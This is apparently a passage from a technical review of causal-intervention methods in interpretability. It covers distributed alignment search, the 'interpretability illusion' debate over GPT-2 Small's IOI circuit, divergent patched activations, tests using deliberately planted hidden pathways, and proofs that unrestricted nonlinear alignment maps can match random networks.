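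Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network trained to judge whether the objects match within both of two pairs or within neither, that is, whether $(w=x)=(y=z)$. DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. A second experiment showed that a perfect score can mislead. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another. But this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts that each represented the identity of one word, so the model had apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them.

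When $k=1$, the subspace is a single direction, given by a unit vector $v$, and the swap reduces to the earlier formula for patching along a direction. If $p=v\cdot n$ is the projection of an activation $n$ on $v$, the patch adds $(p_{\text{source}}-p_{\text{base}})\,v$ to the base activation.

### Two places to look for the position signal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to look for the position signal in GPT-2 Small. They patched between sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with "John and Mary" in place of "Mary and John". The right answer to both is "Mary", but the repeated name, "John", comes second in the first sentence's pair of names and first in the other's. A patch that transfers only the position signal should therefore make the name movers attend to the wrong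 name, so that the model answers "John".

The researchers trained DAS on several hundred pairs of sentences. Half the pairs used the same two names in both sentences, and the other half used four different names. For each pair, training raised the logit of the name that would be correct under the source sentence's position signal, relative to the other name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were not in the training set.

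They ran the search at the last token, at two places in layer 8 that lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. One was the residual stream after the layer, and the other was the hidden layer of the MLP, which has 3,072 neurons. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP, so DAS should find nothing there if it finds only variables that the model uses.

To measure success, Makelov and colleagues calculated how much of the original logit difference the patch removed:

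$$1-\frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}} .$$

On average, the model favors neither name at 100% and prefers the repeated name above 100%. The paper also reports how often the patch flipped the answer.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
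| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The search succeeded in the residual stream, as hoped, but gave a stranger result in the MLP. Replacing the activation along a single direction in the 3,072-dimensional hidden layer removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but replacing the entire hidden layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased that preference.

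### Disconnected and dormant directions

A patch along $v$ works only if two conditions hold. The base and source must have different projections on $v$, since otherwise the patch adds nothing, and a change along $v$ must be able to affect the output. Makelov and colleagues noticed that one component of $v$ can meet the first condition while a different component meets the second.

The first half is a disconnected direction $d$. Its value varies with the input, but no value of it affects the output. The second half is a dormant direction $e$. It could affect the output, but ordinary inputs never change its value enough to matter. Suppose that $d$ and $e$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and let $v=(d+e)/\sqrt2$. If the base and source differ by $\delta$ along $d$ and not at all along $e$, their projections on $v$ differ by $\delta/\sqrt2$, and the patch adds

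$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\,v=\frac{\delta}{2}\,d+\frac{\delta}{2}\,e .$$

The first term does nothing. The second moves the activation along $e$, where neither input had moved it. Patching along $d$ or $e$ alone would have had no effect. If the proportions vary, so that $v=d\cos\alpha+e\sin\alpha$, the shift along $e$ is $\delta\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search that optimises for a large effect should therefore favour an equal mixture of $d$ and $e$.

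Their toy network makes this concrete. It takes a number $x$ and computes

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3 ,$$

so that $y=x$. Nothing reads $h_1$, which makes it disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is zero on every input, which makes it dormant, and $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when the base is $x=1$ and the source is $x'=5$.

| What is patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
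|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole hidden layer | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the fourth row, the two projections are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The dormant unit goes from 0 to 2 and contributes 4 to the output, while $h_3$ keeps its old value of 1. Judged by the output alone, this patch works as well as the one on $h_3$. Makelov and colleagues call this kind of direction an interpretability illusion, because the patch's success suggests that the network uses the direction to carry $x$.

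### Evidence that the MLP direction is of this kind

An MLP's hidden layer affects the rest of the model only through its output matrix, which maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions must map to zero. These dimensions form the matrix's nullspace, and directions within it are disconnected because changes along them don't affect the output. Only the perpendicular dimensions, which form the rowspace, can affect it. Any direction is the sum of a nullspace part and a rowspace part. If patching along a direction changes the answer because its rowspace part already carries the variable, patching along the rowspace part alone should work about as well.

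The effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5% when only the rowspace part was patched. Patching along the nullspace part alone had no effect, as it must. The two parts of the original direction had lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal lengths that the derivation predicts. The nullspace part distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the rowspace part did.

The researchers then looked at what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the direction that most influences the name movers' attention. In ordinary runs, this contribution depended only weakly on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended strongly on the order, with the opposite sign. So the patch made the MLP write a position signal that it does not normally write.

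Makelov and colleagues repeated the search with 100 dimensions, in case the signal occupies a larger subspace of the MLP that one direction captures badly, and met the same problem. Patching the 100-dimensional subspace removed 62% of the logit difference and flipped 13% of answers. When they split every basis vector into its nullspace and rowspace parts and patched all 200 resulting dimensions together, these figures fell to 17% and 2%. In the residual stream, the same treatment hardly changed the result, with the figures going from 190% and 89% to 200% and 86%.

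Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the direction depends on anything the MLP has learned. They trained DAS on the hidden layer of an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as the real one's. To avoid damaging the model, they kept the real MLP in place and added only the change that patching caused in the random one's output. The direction they found reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. This is the best evidence that the direction depends on where the MLP is in the model. The MLP's input already contains the position signal, which the S-inhibition heads have written to the stream, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction of the stream. A search can therefore find a direction that connects the signal to the output, whether or not the MLP makes that connection itself. They expect the same result for any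 unused MLP between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it.

### Why the residual stream direction is more credible

To see which directions the name movers read, Makelov and colleagues computed the gradient of the difference between the name movers' attention to the two names. This gradient gives the direction in the residual stream that shifts that difference most, and computing it requires no patching or training on the model's answers. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions.

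They also adapted the nullspace check. Every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 is read by at least one later component, so they used the query matrices of the three name movers instead. Together these matrices read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The DAS direction had 91% of its length in that subspace, compared with about half for a random direction. Each cell in the following table gives the share of the logit difference removed, then the share of answers flipped.

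| Direction | Whole direction | Rowspace part alone | Nullspace part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, found by DAS | 46.7% / 4.2% | 13.5% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.0% |
| Residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% / 74.8% | 127.5% / 63.1% | 13.9% / 0.4% |
| Residual stream, from the gradient | 111.5% / 45.1% | 106.5% / 40.6% | 2.2% / 0.0% |

The direction should also receive the signal from the right source. When the researchers measured what each head and MLP adds along it at the last token, only the S-inhibition heads' contributions differed between the two name orders. The direction therefore connects the heads that Wang and colleagues found to write the position signal with the heads they found to read it. This is much stronger evidence that the direction carries the model's own variable than the 140.7% is. But it depends on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out by hand, which someone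 using DAS on a new task would not have.

Wang and colleagues left open whether the position signal represents order or distance. The experiment does not settle this either, because reversing the names changes both.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking its results by other means. A signal can bypass an MLP, but everything that earlier layers have computed at a position must pass through the residual stream there. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces for their statistical independence from one another rather than for the effect of patching them. This second precaution matters because an illusory direction can exist even at a bottleneck, as it does in the toy network, where all information passes through $h$ and the illusory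 direction is in $h$.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, do not dispute the algebra. They object to the word "illusion", and they begin with the toy network. Everyone agrees that $h_3$, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the input there. But $h_3$ is not perpendicular to the nullspace of the output weights (0, 2, 1). It splits into a nullspace part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a rowspace part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same base and source as before, patching along $h_3$ gives 5. Patching with the rowspace part alone gives

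$$y=1+\big[(4,0,4)\cdot(0,0.4,0.2)\big]\times\big[(0,0.4,0.2)\cdot(0,2,1)\big]=1+0.8\times1=1.8 .$$

Four fifths of the effect has disappeared, so the test that showed the MLP direction to be an illusion would give the same result for the toy network's one accepted direction.

The figure of 1.8 comes from using the rowspace part at its original length of 0.45, whereas the patching formula requires a unit vector. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the parts, and they expect this to make the apparent illusion larger. In the toy network, rescaling removes it, because $h_3$ then passes the check with an output of 5. But the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also gives 5 with rescaling, and without it gives 2.6, which makes it look better than $h_3$. The check therefore cannot pick out the accepted direction in the toy network either way, so the objection holds there.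 The objection does not explain the fall to 13.5% in GPT-2 Small, because those experiments used rescaled parts.

Wu and colleagues use the example to argue more generally that activations will normally vary in null directions. The region of the space that real activations occupy depends on earlier layers, while the nullspace depends on later weights, so there is no reason for the two to be perpendicular. A good description of a variable may therefore include some variation in null directions, and on this view relying on the nullspace is not a sign of error. The argument does show that a large nullspace part doesn't prove an illusion, but it doesn't explain the random-weights result, which concerns whether the MLP's learned computation matters at all.

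They also point out that the toy network has more than one correct description. If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, so that the illusory direction becomes an axis, the network computes

$$y=x-x+x .$$

The first term comes from the illusory direction, the second from the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane, and the third from $h_3$. Patching the first term gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the illusory direction carries $x$ on every run, and the perpendicular direction always cancels its effect.

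Makelov and colleagues had considered this reading and accepted that it is possible in the toy network, where nothing makes one set of axes better than another. They thought it unlikely in GPT-2 Small, because it would mean that nearly every MLP between a writer and a reader contains two strong signals that cancel almost exactly, and that even random MLPs do. They also argued that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so a description that keeps them separate is preferable to one that mixes them by rotating the axes. This preference is a judgement about what makes a good explanation, since both descriptions are algebraically valid.

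### Was 4.2% a failed search?

A simpler objection is that the MLP direction rarely changes the model's answer. GPT-2 Small gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and the direction flips only 4.2% of answers. Wu and colleagues regularly see much higher values when DAS finds a real variable, such as about 85% in a study of Alpaca, a larger language model. They conclude that the search in the MLP found no relevant structure, and that the result looks like a success only under a different metric. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 in a two-way choice removes about half of the logit difference, but the model still favours the right name. Their own replication gave an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so a researcher who judged DAS by IIA would have rejected the MLP direction without a nullspace check.

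That is a good practical defence of DAS, but a component with a low IIA may still contain something relevant. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS on single heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together scored under 20%, though both are S-inhibition heads. Four heads perform S-inhibition, so changing one seldom changes the answer. For the same reason, Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of almost half the logit difference is large for one component. The MLP direction differs from those heads because patching the whole MLP has no such effect, a difference that can't be detected from the flip rate alone.

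In a second experiment in the 2023 paper, Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers to change recalled facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often succeeded completely, so this experiment avoids the problem of low flip rates. The effect vanished when the researchers removed the nullspace part of the direction or patched the whole layer. But they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues observe, such a direction may only mean "give the other answer", and there is no evidence that it would work for other facts. The IOI experiment is a better test of whether DAS can find a misleading direction that generalises, because it used new names and a new template.

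The two groups are not strictly opposed, since Atticus Geiger, first author of the DAS paper, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the critique (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effect of patching the whole is, to a first approximation, the sum of the effects of patching each part. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the IOI experiment, patching the MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%, so on this approximation patching the remaining dimensions would increase it by about 55%.

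Their two-dimensional example shows that such a push need not be a separate mechanism. Suppose the input changes an activation only along the first axis, by (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second. Patching the whole activation does nothing. Patching along the diagonal between the axes changes the output by ½, and patching along the other diagonal changes it by −½. Each diagonal again combines a disconnected direction (the first axis) with a dormant one (the second), and the "cancelling" signal exists only because we split the change along diagonals.

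The comparison also raises a doubt about the accepted direction. In the residual stream, patching the DAS direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole stream removed only 123.6%, so part of the direction's effect exceeds what the network itself produces there. Patching the gradient direction, which was not trained to have a large effect, removed 111.5%. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most excesses of this kind to the training objective. Across fourteen models, DAS with a cross-entropy loss usually had a much larger effect than patching the whole state just before the output. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match that effect rather than exceed it. Makelov and colleagues had trained their directions to maximise a logit difference, which also rewards an effect larger than the network's own. The mechanistic evidence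 still supports a position signal in the residual stream close to the DAS direction, but the exact direction and the size of its effect partly depend on how DAS searched for it.

Patching the whole state is an easy check, and it would have immediately cast doubt on the MLP direction. But it cannot identify the right direction by itself. In the toy network, patching the illusory direction and patching the whole hidden layer both give 5, so comparing the sizes of the effects doesn't expose the problem. The check also doesn't settle the dispute over the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion", and the MLP direction does show what a change at that place could make GPT-2 Small do. But the claim that the model uses the direction to answer the question is about ordinary runs, and the evidence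 about those runs is against it. Later work, including *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), examines more generally the unnatural activations that interventions create, and some researchers have since tested such methods on models whose true mechanism they know.

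## Testing interventions on models with planted hidden pathways

Few tasks have a circuit as well mapped as IOI's, so researchers usually can't tell whether a successful patch worked through a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs never trigger. One way around this is to plant such a pathway in a model, because the researcher then knows which patches depend on it.

### Why patching produces unnatural activations

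In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues measured how much patched activations differ from ordinary ones. They tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: DAS, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of input. With each method, the patched activations differed more from a sample of ordinary activations than a second ordinary sample did.

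Swapping individual coordinates between activations can produce a point outside the region the originals came from. Suppose that the activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. The points $c+(r,0)$ and $c+(0,r)$ both lie on its edge. If we take the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other, we get $c+(r,r)$, which is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, since it contains every combination of its coordinates' values. With any other convex shape, patching enough pairs will produce a point outside it.

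### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call this departure divergence. They consider it harmless to most claims if later layers ignore it. For example, if later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, a patch can produce a combination of values that never occurs naturally and still have no effect. They consider divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after the patch.

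Their example is a layer with four inputs and three units:

$$\begin{aligned}g_1&=\text{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\\ g_2&=\text{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\\ g_3&=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero. Each class has two ordinary activations, and the average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to each B activation.

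| Activation | $h$ | $g$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

Both patches change the answer to A, so a test that checks only the answer would count both as successes. But the first patch works entirely through $g_3$, which is zero on all four ordinary activations. The second works through $g_1$, as the first ordinary A activation does.

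A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. When Grant and colleagues extended this network with an input from the surrounding context, the first patched activation gave A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others.

As in the dispute over the MLP direction, a hidden pathway weakens the claim that the model normally uses a direction, but the direction may still be able to control the answer.

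### Training interventions to stay close to ordinary activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second loss to DAS. For each patch, they find ordinary inputs on which the causal model's variables already have the values that the patch should produce. They average the activations from those inputs to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, the counterfactual latent vector, and penalise the patched activation $\hat h$ for differing from it in position or direction:

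$$\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}=\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}}).$$

On a task in Alpaca, giving this loss a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a small synthetic classifier, training used only a version of the loss restricted to the subspaces assigned to the variables, with no reward for the right answer. Measured divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. The subspaces also transferred better to classes absent from training.

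The loss penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike, so reducing it makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. Grant and colleagues offer only an approximate way to tell the two apart. They fit a flat surface to the ordinary activations nearest the patched one, take the part of the patched activation that lies off this surface, and add that part to other ordinary activations. If the output never changes, they classify the divergence as harmless. Measuring how well such a check works requires a model whose hidden pathways are known.

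### Planting a pathway

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In their agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In their gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". They patched the residual stream at the subject or the last token and planted the pathway in an MLP two or four layers later.

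Each planted unit computes

$$a(x)=\text{ReLU}(u\cdot\tilde x-b),\qquad b=\max_{x\in\mathcal D}(u\cdot\tilde x)+\delta,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the MLP's input at the last token, $u$ is a chosen direction and $\mathcal D$ is the set of benchmark prompts. The margin $\delta$ is a random value between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of $u\cdot\tilde x$. No benchmark prompt reaches the threshold $b$, so the unit is zero on all of them and the model answers exactly as before.

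Suppose that $u\cdot\tilde x$ has a standard deviation of 1 and never exceeds 3 on the benchmark, and $\delta=0.5$. The threshold is then 3.5, and a patch that pushes $u\cdot\tilde x$ to 4.5 gives $a=1$. Liu and Chen scaled each unit so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation changes the logit difference by about 3, which can easily reverse an answer.

The hidden units were planted 24 at a time. Half respond to directions along which ordinary activations vary a lot, so a patch can trigger them by moving activations too far along those directions. The other half respond to directions along which ordinary activations hardly vary, like the dormant directions in the dispute over DAS. The pathways fall into four families, which differ in where the units' output goes.

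| Family | Where the output goes | What looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | new units that write to the residual stream | units that are normally zero become active |
| Hijack | one existing neuron | the neuron leaves its normal range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | the neurons leave their normal ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each clipped to its normal range | only the combination of values |

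Because Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off, they can measure the logit difference of every patched run with them (LD) and without them ($\text{LD}_{\text{off}}$). They call an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin:

$$\text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD}-\text{LD}_{\text{off}})>|\text{LD}|/2 .$$

A wrong-mechanism success is a patch that produces the intended answer but would not have done so with the pathways off. Suppose a patch succeeds with a logit difference of 4. If switching the pathways off lowers the difference to 1.5, they supplied 2.5 of the 4, so the patch is pathway-dominated but would still have succeeded without them. If the difference falls to −1 instead, the patch is both pathway-dominated and a wrong-mechanism success.

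The study covers 928 configurations, which differ in model, task, patched site, pathway and random seed. It ran 1,405,500 interventions in total, with 1,500 on most configurations. These included full patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths and several versions of DAS.

### Looking at the patched site

Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-mechanism successes can be detected by how unnatural the patched activation looks. They measured its distance to the nearest ordinary activation and its distance from a flat surface fitted to its neighbours (local PCA distance). They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

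On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen think this is probably because a small change in activations can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The distances score better when the comparison includes failed patches, but researchers need to know which successful patches to trust.

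Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 depending on the model and task. This matters for the library documented in *reward-lens*, which uses Mahalanobis distance to flag patched activations and classifies a flagged activation as pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect. Almost any successful patch has an effect that large, so the classification of successful patches depends mainly on distance.

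### Clamping what comes after it

Liu and Chen instead measure how much of the answer depends on unusual activity in the layers after the patch. They call this Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC).

1. For each later MLP neuron, record its range at the last token over ordinary prompts that lead to a given answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Apply the patch and note the answer and the logit difference.
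3. Repeat the patched run, but force every neuron to stay within its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers receive the clamped values.
4. Divide the loss in logit difference by the model's typical margin:

$$\text{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD}-\text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median}\,|\text{LD}|}.$$

If the logit difference falls from 4 to 1 and the typical margin is 2, HPC is 1.5. Harmless divergence that does not affect later layers gives an HPC of zero. A variant of HPC first moves each layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to 30 similar ordinary activations, to detect unusual combinations of individually normal values.

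The table gives the range of AUROCs across both tasks and all four models, counting only successful patches. "Unit-visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed families.

| Detector | Unit-visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour or local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' check | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
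| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well on the unit-visible families, as we should expect. For the silent family, clamping forces the planted units to zero, which is nearly the operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen therefore treat the unit-visible families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test. On in-range pathways, ordinary clamping did well only for agreement in GPT-2 Small. Projection raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models, but no detector was reliable for the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

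The scores also vary more than the table shows. For unit-visible pathways in GPT-2 Small's gender task, clamping scores averaged 0.83 to 0.87 across configurations, but only 0.68 to 0.77 when Liu and Chen pooled the interventions. Rerunning one configuration on different hardware reduced wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

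Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models with planted pathways. The next table shows how many of DAS's successes were pathway-dominated for the three unit-visible families.

| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

In GPT-2 Small's gender task, DAS changed the answer as intended in 87–91% of cases, which would normally count as strong evidence of a gender variable. Nearly all of those successes relied on units that no benchmark prompt activates. DAS will use a shortcut when it is easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2 Small's agreement task, where the natural signal is strong, DAS mostly did not use the shortcut.

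Liu and Chen also tested DAS without letting it use the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which activations at the site vary most. In GPT-2 Small, the restricted DAS still succeeded on 12–26% of gender examples with unit-visible pathways, and every success was pathway-dominated.

Liu and Chen then tested a penalty on GPT-2 Small only. It resembles Grant and colleagues' loss but applies to the MLP activations after the patched site. On the gender task, it cut the pathway-dominated share of ordinary DAS successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, 92–100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated, because the penalty can't redirect the search to the model's own variable when that variable is out of reach.

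### Models with nothing planted

The planted pathways show what a detector can find and what DAS will exploit, but not how often such pathways arise in training, especially since Liu and Chen made them strong enough to reverse answers. To look for pathways that arose naturally, they applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted the successes with an HPC above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical margin.

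For standard interventions in GPT-2 Small and the Pythia models, the share was at most 0.8%. Restricted DAS also produced no evidence of hidden pathways in Pythia-6.9B. It succeeded on 24–33% of examples when only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction were excluded, but none of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. It more likely succeeded because the model's own signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

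Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Standard interventions showed nothing, but when restricted DAS excluded one or four of the main directions, HPC was above 1 in 30–32% of its agreement successes (49 of 154 and 47 of 155) and 12–14% of its gender successes. All of these cases came from patches at the last token and involved normally active neurons pushed outside their ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates because no hidden pathway was planted to confirm the diagnosis, and because clamping can exaggerate a dependence if later layers react to it.

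Liu and Chen ran a control on the planted models that helps interpret the low rates elsewhere. The same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. A rate near zero is therefore good evidence against wrong-mechanism successes through unit-visible pathways, but almost no evidence about those through in-range pathways.

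The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and there is evidence that effects can take other routes. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 places in six small unmodified models. At 4,300 of them, DAS moved the output toward the intended answer even though patching the whole state had no significant effect in that direction. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Freezing the attention weights after the patch reduced their total by about three quarters.

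A patch can even support a false claim without producing unusual activity. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an absurd causal model on unmodified Pythia-1B, in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". They used a slightly more flexible version of DAS, which applies a linear map to two coordinates after the rotation. The intervention succeeded by linking two real but unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the subjects' genders and one that controls the verb's number.

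Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible case in Llama-3.1-8B, where the same method appeared to locate the carried 1 in two-digit addition. But deleting the two dimensions the method used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model can add almost as well without them.

In such a case, other inputs may naturally produce the patched activation. Clamping would then probably miss the problem, because it compares later activity with ordinary runs that give the same answer. If the patch makes Pythia-1B choose "are" the way it normally does for plural subjects, every neuron can stay within the range seen in those runs, even though the model doesn't use gender to choose verbs.

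## Why random networks can pass the interchange test

The method that made gender seem to control verb number in Pythia-1B was only slightly more flexible than DAS. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) had already proved that a method with no limit on its flexibility can match nearly any network to any algorithm for the network's task. The paper also reported an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 100% for language models with random weights.

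### Alignment maps

To swap a variable between two runs, researchers need to say which part of an activation holds it. An alignment map $\phi$ rewrites the activation in new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. It must be reversible, because the network can only continue from an ordinary activation:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=\phi^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}})+P\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big],$$

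where $P$ keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the rest to zero. If $\phi$ changes nothing, this swaps neurons. If $\phi$ is a rotation, it is DAS.

The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function, and some variables would need a nonlinear one. Suppose a two-dimensional activation encodes a quantity as its distance from the origin. Polar coordinates make that distance a single coordinate, which no rotation can do. With base (3, 4) and source (0, 10), replacing the base's distance of 5 with the source's distance of 10 and keeping the base's angle gives (6, 8).

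Sutter and colleagues used reversible residual networks (RevNets) as their nonlinear maps. A RevNet layer splits a vector into two halves and adds to each half a learned nonlinear function of the other, so subtraction can undo the layer. More layers make the map more flexible. As in DAS, training adjusts only the map.

### Why an unrestricted map always works

A small example illustrates the proof. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and correctly outputs whether both are 1. Its two-dimensional hidden layer gives each of the four possible inputs a different activation. We can number the inputs 1 to 4 in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), and map the activation of input $k$ to the coordinates $(k,k)$. The first coordinate stands for the hypothesised variable, but either coordinate alone identifies the whole input.

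Now take input 2 as the base and input 4 as the source. The swap gives (4, 2). No ordinary input produces that point, so we can choose which activation $\phi^{-1}$ returns for it. Suppose the hypothesis is that the variable is $x_1$ and the network then combines it with $x_2$. After the swap both are 1, so we choose an unused activation from which the network outputs "true". Suppose instead the hypothesis is that the variable is whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, and the network then combines this with $x_1$. That also computes the right function, but here it predicts "false" because the base's $x_1$ is 0, so we choose an unused activation that leads to "false".

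Doing this for all twelve pairs of different inputs gives either hypothesis an IIA of 100%. The map has become a lookup table of the answers that the hypothesis predicts, so the score doesn't depend on how the network combines its inputs. The full proof, which rests on five assumptions, repeats the construction layer by layer, with a spare coordinate in each layer to carry forward everything else about the input.

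| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are countable | Unused activations are left over for the table | True of text and digital images |
| Different inputs have different activations in every layer | The map can tell which input it is dealing with | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, apart from rounding |
| From every layer, some activation leads to each answer | Every entry in the table has somewhere to point | Can fail for large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice |
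| The network has room for the variables in the right order, plus a spare coordinate per layer | The variables need separate coordinates | True of most reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Without a swap, the map cannot change the answer | False of untrained networks |

The last assumption matters less than it seems to. In the example, it affects only the four pairs in which base and source are the same input. On the other twelve pairs, the map could produce the predicted answers even if the network got every ordinary input wrong. This is how a random network can score near 100%, even though the theorem does not strictly cover such a network.

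The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find one from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

### Trained and untrained networks

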